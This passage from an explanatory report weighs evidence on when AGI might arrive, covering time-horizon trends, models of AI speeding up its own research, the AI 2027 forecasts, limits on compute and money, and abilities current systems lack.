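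For the November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes no measure of how quickly models are improving at either task, and without one nobody can extend a trend for judgement as they can for code.

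METR tried another approach in July, comparing costs. Volunteers have spent two years finding ways to train a small language model faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to do the same task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the AI models were cheaper than people only for budgets below $3,300 at best, and that two of the six made no real progress. The two newest improved on the record by 1% and 1.5%.

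In November, SemiAnalysis published a test of long professional assignments. The best model completed 12% of them, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One assignment requires the model to search about 2,000 files for the facts of a private-equity deal. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the everyday tasks. These results cast doubt on the idea that a system with a one-week horizon can do a week of anyone's work.

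The most direct evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and that Google's reach it on tasks of 9 minutes. Estimates based on ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

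A constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates by about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much more serious problem because the doubling time for real work would then be longer than METR's.

OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. Logistic curves through the two success rates, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled every five months, close to METR's pace. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling only every 19 months. Neither estimate is OpenAI's, and the 80% one is especially rough because it extends the curves to tasks far shorter than those in the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they now give the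 agents harder work, the real improvement is larger than the figures show.

A horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success on real work would have to double 12.9 times to reach a working year. AI would get there in early 2032 if each doubling took five months, and in early 2047 if each took 19. To get there by the end of 2036, the horizon would have to double at least every nine and a half months, and by the end of 2040, at least every 13 months.

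## Whether AI speeds up AI research

Extending a measured trend assumes that progress will continue at its past pace. Most forecasts of AGI before 2030 assume that progress will speed up, because AI systems will do more of the research that improves AI. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

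People now call this recursive self-improvement, but the phrase has several meanings. METR (2026) notes in a July research note that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Some feedback has existed for years, so a forecast depends on how strong it is.

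### A model of the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard model of economic growth to AI. In the model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation. By one measure, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

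The growth rate of *A* depends on research effort, *R*, and on how much researchers have already discovered:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *λ* is how strongly extra effort speeds up discovery, and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns parameter is *r* = *λ*/*β*. If effort grows steadily, *A* doubles *r* times for every doubling of effort. If *r* is 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its efficiency.

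While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling *A* lets those chips do twice as much research. *R* then grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate becomes *A*^(*λ*−*β*). If *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows.

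Each doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. In the table, *λ* is set to 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4 months |

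In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into three and a half years. Algorithms can't improve without limit, so this couldn't happen, but the acceleration could still be very large before it ended.

Research also takes experiments, and AI labour can't replace the chips that run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. If labour accounts for a share *a* of research effort and experiments for the remainder, doubling the AI workforce multiplies effort by only 2^*a*, and progress accelerates on its own only if *a* × *r* is above 1. This means *r* must be above 2 if *a* is a half, and above 3 if *a* is a third, which is roughly the share of model-development costs that one estimate attributes to researchers' salaries.

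The share may also shrink as AI labour becomes plentiful, since a thousand extra researchers add little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

People can also be the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Under that law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts dominate. If coding took 60% of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would work only 2.5 times as fast.

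Some accelerations would also end early. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI may also get much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at law or management. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. Scores on research benchmarks could then rise sharply while AGI was still years away.

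### What AI contributes to research now

The most direct evidence is research uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up research. Estimates for the past year differ so much that forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. Most of the estimates below come from Cunningham and colleagues and from the AI Futures Project.

| Evidence | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of developers' speed | 1.04 to 1.2 times | Developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part |
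| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers judged their own gains |
| Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 1.7 times | One person's judgement |
| Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | About 4 times | Staff judged their own gains and their employer's product |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | More code is not the same as more progress |

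METR's measured result is the lowest, and METR thinks it is biased downwards. The higher figures count what individuals produce, much of which may be lost in review or in waiting for experiments. The overall pace of progress has risen less than individual output. Anthropic's internal capability index has risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025, but Epoch AI's index for the whole industry shows no doubling. So nobody has yet established a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, let alone a fourfold increase.

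Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. If those models were biased towards work like their own, the 26% would be too high. That bias would explain the rise only if it had grown over the six months, or if the later work was harder to judge.

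OpenAI made a similar claim the same month, saying it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern, and it needs a good deal of supervision because OpenAI's coding agents still fail at most four- to eight-hour research tasks when they work alone. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

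OpenAI's spending suggests that its researchers find the agents useful. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no agent computing in February, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 a year. However, researchers can spend a lot on agents that help only a little.

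Besides writing code, researchers have to choose which experiments are worth running and notice when an approach has failed, a skill they call taste. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with people's choices. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans. Those tasks had verifiable answers, which real research questions often lack until much later.

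Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes rapid gains on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test 15 months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than finding one, and Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

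Original research is a harder test. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and newer models have come out since, but the outcome fits two other studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In one, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, while the other found weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

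### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available estimates into a rough test of whether a one-point gain in AI ability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), leads to research that produces at least one more point.

They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Past data suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. To sustain an acceleration, one point of AI ability must therefore make research about 15% more productive (15 × 0.065 is roughly 1). Their estimate from reported engineering gains is 9%, which would add about 0.6 of a point. The loop is too weak at present, though they think it is getting stronger.

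Even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could speed up progress considerably. If a point gained from better chips leads to 0.6 of a point from faster research, which leads to another 0.35 and so on, the total gain is about 2.4 points.

The 9% depends heavily on the assumed productivity gain, however. A fourfold gain over 15 points of the index, about a year's progress, gives 9% a point, but a twofold gain would give only 5%. The threshold could also be lower. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below their estimate of the current return.

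The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the index. At 0.065 points per 1% (compounded), a tenfold gain would add 15 points a year. That equals the index's entire annual rise, although companies were also using far more computing power. A threefold gain would add seven points, and hardware could explain the rest. This supports the more cautious threshold, provided that algorithms and hardware affect the index in the same way.

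Ramez Naam also thinks AI has sped up AI research only a little so far, mainly because he sees little improvement in how reliably agents do real research work. If AI were already accelerating its own development, the industry's overall pace should have changed more than it has.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" for AI progress, similar to the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. It compares how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement with how fast research gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. The number could pass 1 while progress still looked ordinary, just as an epidemic may have few cases early on even though each one causes several more. Progress could also be rapid for other reasons while the number was below 1.

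In a September 2026 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also raised the possibility of a turning point. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, both of METR, don't rule it out either, and write in METR's note that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck they examined. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast the return is rising. An increase from 9% to 15% a point would be enough to cross the threshold, but the companies have not published the spending and productivity data that would show how soon that might happen.

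### AI 2027 and the model behind it

The best-known forecasts built on this loop come from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding at a leading company, then research, and soon becomes superintelligent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

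In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind the scenario with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model tracks five milestones and simulates how fast a leading company's AI improves, given the company's computing power, its staff and the work its AI already does.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
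| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people at those tasks by twice their lead over the median professional |

The fourth milestone is the closest to AGI. The model reaches it by converting research ability into general ability, a step its makers call very rough. That roughness is a serious weakness if the acceleration turns out to be narrow.

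Coding matters most until the automated coder arrives. After that, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the benefit of faster coding, and progress depends increasingly on taste. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but useful experiments become harder to find. With Lifland's central estimates, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, much like the row for *r* = 0.8. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In 17%, they shorten at least as fast as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

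The new model's date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one's. Two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much automated research would speed up progress before that milestone. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the rate of progress permanently, and a bug exaggerated how much early systems would help. Including experiments in the model added another year, slower growth in computing power and staff added one more, and the last year came mostly from revised estimates of the time-horizon trend. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting errors and omissions in the model, and little of it from disappointing AI progress.

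The personal forecasts moved back toward earlier dates in the spring. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

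FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* says that forecasts drifted towards FutureSearch's own more cautious one during 2025, then moved back quickly in early 2026. Both the evidence and the forecasters' opinion of what it needed to show changed in those months.

### Extrapolating the speed-up

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. It favours extrapolating coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, the project assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a regular interval until *u* is so high that a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI.

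Kokotajlo estimated that uplift, *u*, was 2 in August, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. For *u* − 1 to rise from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one of his estimates at a time.

| Assumption | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | Late 2027 |
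| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | Autumn 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | Spring 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling every ten months | Early 2030 |

Even the lowest value in METR's range delays the date by only two years. The doubling time needs better evidence, because it relies heavily on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the increase may come from comparing different people and different averages.

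A reader of the AI Futures Project's update raised the more basic objection that a tool that makes programmers 20 times as fast may still be useless without them, so uplift may be a poor guide to when a company can do without programmers. One reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how much work remains. That is plausible for writing code but less so for deciding what to build, where someone has to be responsible for the result.

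The other new method extrapolates revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Readers objected that sales can grow through trials and financing deals without AI becoming more capable. Kokotajlo found it striking that revenue, uplift and time horizons gave almost the same date. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. They admit that their choices may have leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

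### How the forecasters grade themselves

The AI Futures Project also compares the pace of real events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it used a figure of about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the automated coder arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of that pace it would arrive after 2.33 years, in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

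This calculation assumes that the delay will continue in the same proportion. Research uplift has lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario came out. Since the later part of the scenario depends on uplift, uplift should count for more than it does in an average.

The forecasters also say they were wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and the leading American company to have much better security. They call their forecast of public attention their largest error. They did well at predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. They have dropped some of the oldest predictions from the comparison, so the August score isn't a complete record of the scenario's accuracy.

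### The dates that follow

According to a reader who quoted the project's August forecast page, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027. That median is more than a year earlier than the 2030 median in the distribution that Forethought reproduced. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model produced higher probabilities, which he lowered because they felt too confident.

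Lifland last gave a full set of dates for the automated coder in December 2025, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The percentages in the table come from lognormal curves fitted to these figures. Kokotajlo's curve uses his August median and the 6% chance he gave in December that AGI would not exist by 2050. None of the three published the percentages in the table.

| Forecaster | Milestone | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2040 |
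|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Top-expert-dominating AI | 84% | 89% |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 84% | 88% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 62% | 69% |

Lifland's probabilities should be somewhat higher now, because he has since moved his median about two years earlier. Kokotajlo and Halstead work from the same model, but Kokotajlo is as confident of AI that matches top experts at everything as Halstead is of AI that can take over coding. Much of the difference must come from their own judgement of how quickly AI that can take over coding leads to AI that matches top experts.

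In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. His milestone is close to the superhuman AI researcher, so it could come before AGI.

Clark's forecast is more cautious than his company's official one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has since described a future in which people keep directing the research while AI multiplies their output, and believes it is on that path. The company thinks a stall is unlikely because the trends haven't flattened.

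The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are conditional on companies moving as fast as the technology allows. Halstead, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this would be more informative than trying to allow for various degrees of slowdown. Their unconditional dates would be later.

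## Limits on resources, missing abilities and deliberate pauses

The AI Futures Project chose its dates on the assumption that nothing holds developers back. But developers could run short of money, chips or power, current methods could lack an ability that AGI needs, or companies and governments could decide to slow down. A shortage would slow progress from the time it began, and a missing ability could delay AGI for as long as nobody knows how to supply it. A pause would delay AGI by roughly the length of the pause.

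### How long the inputs can keep growing

Most of the trends in the last few sections depend on developers using much more computing power every year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, *The finances of AI* and *AI energy use* summarise how fast the inputs to AI development were growing in 2026.

| Input | Recent growth | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Chip factories, memory |
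| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | Construction times |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months | Power stations, permits |
| Infrastructure spending by five big technology companies | About 70% a year | Cash from their businesses, which grows 23% a year |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | Fourfold a year | Revenue and investors |

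The five companies are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. On these trends, in about the third quarter of 2026 their spending would overtake the cash their businesses generate. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

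A chart by the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows forecast spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying almost flat until 2030. The flat forecast is weak evidence of a plateau, because analysts have been too cautious before. Between January and July, they raised their forecast for 2026 from roughly $485 billion to $730 billion.

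A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so flat spending of $1.1 trillion a year would pay for 29 gigawatts a year if it all went on such centres. That is about the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. But the trends behind the early dates require capacity to multiply every year, which is much faster than adding the same amount each year.

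Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, using Anthropic as its test case. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Whether this growth can continue depends on revenue. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, puts the leading companies' annualised revenue at about $100 billion and says that revenue has more than tripled each year since 2022. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, which would require AI to take over a large part of the world's office work.

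Chips are harder to buy with borrowed money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them, so their share can double only once more before further growth depends on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that from 2029, ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production, even at full capacity. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power grows by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), which 80,000 Hours rounds to 50%. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with about two at today's rate of tripling each year.

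Electricity looks less likely to be the first limit. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold expansion would take 40%. This would require many new power stations, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price. The time it takes to build data centres may be a greater problem than the price of electricity. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects Meta's much larger Hyperion to take four to five years. With lead times that long, a company has to commit its money before it knows whether its current models will be profitable.

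Text for training models is also running out, and *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that developers will have used up the natural supply by about 2029. They can get around this by having a model attempt many problems and training the next model on the correct solutions. This works well in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and less well where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct.

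In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that all these inputs could keep growing until 2030. It named tighter regulation, a change of mood among investors and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons growth might fall short. The figures for 2026 so far broadly support this finding, but they don't support assuming the same growth in the 2030s.

### Ord's slowdown and the falling price of thinking

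Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays on computing power, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". His main concern is reinforcement learning. Developers used only a tiny fraction of training compute for it in 2024, so they could expand it very quickly. Ord thought it could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. By October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning took up most of training compute, so it can now grow only about as fast as the total.

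Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning. Longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive, and a company can't spread this cost over all its users as it can with training. He compared two curves that OpenAI published for a mathematics exam. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from longer reasoning.

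In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks need longer reasoning but doubts that the cost will stay high. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to solve about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. That December, a newer model needed 5 million. The newer model's price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost generally falls five- to tenfold a year. It also considers Ord's figure of 10,000 unreliable, because he had to read it off a chart with no numbers on one axis and because training methods have improved since.

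Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord's argument applies to the first system that can do something new, and Epoch AI's to what the same ability costs a year or two later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on benchmarks had come from using more expensive models, and that the price of any given score fell remarkably fast. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models cost more to run partly because they now take on larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more.

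The dispute therefore matters most for definitions that include a price. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If the first capable system cost 100 times as much as human labour, its price would have to fall 20-fold, which would take between 16 and 22 months at Epoch AI's rates. Epoch AI warns that cheap models trained to imitate expensive ones do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the fall could take longer.

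Ord acknowledged that his timing might be wrong. He said that scores on some benchmarks might keep rising because the benchmarks ignore cost, and that developers might find a new way to turn computing power into ability. Fast progress in 2026 doesn't count against a forecast that begins in 2027.

### Why dates fall before 2030 or scatter beyond it

80,000 Hours expects that by 2028 to 2032, either AI will be good enough to fund its own growth and do much of its own research, or progress will slow. If only growth in computing power slows, it expects progress that now takes two years to take three to five. If growth in the number of researchers also slows, it expects the same progress to take five to seven years.

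To see how this affects forecasts, suppose we measure the distance to AGI in years of progress at today's pace, starting from the end of 2026. Suppose also that the pace holds until the end of 2029 and then drops to a half or a third, roughly the midpoints of the article's two ranges.

| Distance to AGI at today's pace | No slowdown | Half pace from 2030 | One-third pace from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
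| 2 years | End of 2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 4 years | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2032 |
| 6 years | End of 2032 | End of 2035 | End of 2038 |
| 10 years | End of 2036 | End of 2043 | End of 2050 |

The slowdown doesn't affect a forecast that AGI is two years away. But if one person thinks AGI would take six years without a slowdown and another thinks ten, the four-year gap between their dates grows to eight years at half pace and 12 at a third. If AGI were equally likely to take any length of time from zero to 14 years without a slowdown, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2036 would be 71% without a slowdown, 46% at half pace and 38% at a third. By the end of 2040, the chances would be 100%, 61% and 48%.

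80,000 Hours puts about 40% on AI with transformative effects before roughly 2030, 30% on the years from then to the end of 2035, and 30% on everything else. That is about 13 percentage points a year at first and 5 points a year afterwards. This gives a ten-year probability of a little over 70%, as long as there is no major pause. The article says, however, that these odds can easily move by 25 points from one day to the next.

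*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a longer delay, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Matching the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that flat investment wouldn't stop progress. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.4 times, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

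The disagreement is about whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate. Improving them takes chips for experiments and ever more researchers, so progress would probably slow along with the other inputs, unless AI had replaced most of the researchers by then. The reply's figure of 4.2-fold is therefore too optimistic for a long plateau, but the estimate of 20 to 25 years puts too little weight on gains that don't come from training compute.

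### Abilities that current systems lack

More computing power brings AGI closer only if the methods that use it can produce every ability AGI needs. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents didn't yet work well enough to replace an employee, partly because they couldn't keep learning. If a user told them something, they wouldn't remember it later.

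Karpathy's other reason was reliability. He had led self-driving at Tesla, where he found that each further "nine", from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much effort as the last. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, and at 99% it has an 82% chance. Longer jobs need more nines, and a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps requires 99.99% reliability on each one. The calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the job, so it underestimates agents that notice and correct their errors.

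Karpathy's forecast of a decade ends in 2035, within the ten-year view, though many people cite him as a sceptic. He also changed his mind about coding agents two months after calling agents "slop", when he tried newer ones and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He was commenting on programming tools, not giving a new date for AGI, but the comment shows how quickly one of his reasons for forecasting a decade had weakened.

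Yann LeCun objects to language models themselves. In 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he gave the example of an object on a table. Anyone can see that pushing the table moves the object too, but LeCun believed that no text explained this, so a model trained on text would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

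The argument may still hold even though the example failed. Meta later built IntPhys 2, a test in which models must classify videos as physically possible or impossible. In October 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Evidently a model can learn to describe the physical world in words without being able to recognise when a video shows something physically impossible.

LeCun is also much less sceptical about early dates than about language models. In 2025 he said that human-level AI was "several years" away, not centuries and perhaps not decades. If he is right that it requires a different method, the date depends on when that method works, which he apparently expects fairly soon.

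Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are fluent but unreliable, because they invent facts and fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data. His view gained some support when GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, although Anthropic's models did so far less often. A test from November 2026 also fits his complaint. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

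The usual reply is that reliability is improving too. On METR's tasks, the length of task that models complete with 80% success has grown about as fast as the length they complete with 50% success. On OpenAI's real research tasks, however, the rough estimate given earlier is that the length rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. Marcus's argument for late dates is therefore strongest for real work, but the data on real work are also the poorest.

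In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) argued that people do the hard part of every problem AI solves, by turning a vague difficulty into a precise task with a checkable goal. He also thought that models couldn't solve new problems that require insight. His example is covering a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. Trying arrangements could take a very long time, but the insight is that each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement can work.

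AI has since produced many results that look like insight. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems, and in October it published hundreds of papers, some without a formal check. If even a fraction of these results are correct, Roitblat was wrong about insight. But mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, so the results are little evidence of whether AI can turn a vague difficulty into a problem worth solving.

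### What a score of 57% can predict

The ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, turns the question of missing abilities into numbers. Each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
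| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reached the forecast described earlier by judging how large an advance would be needed to close each gap. They were optimistic about most of the gaps because scores were already rising. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 44% and GPT-5 scored 71%, compared with 89% for people. They expect a breakthrough in storing memories that is about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024 but smaller than the transformer.

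The forecast is Khoja's alone. He gives a 50% chance that a model scoring above 95% will be released by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures. A lognormal curve through them gives about 98% by the end of 2036 and over 99% by the end of 2040. Khoja didn't publish those later percentages, and they allow almost no chance that the memory problem will be hard to solve.

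The two totals give only weak support to his median. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would pass 95% in the autumn of 2028, which appears to match his median. But two totals can't show whether the rate is steady, and the gains came from different abilities than the ones still missing. Ten of the 30 points came from adding vision and hearing, which GPT-4 didn't have at all, and another ten came from mathematics and language, where no more points are available. The scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed didn't improve, and these abilities account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If they never improved, the total could not rise above 77%.

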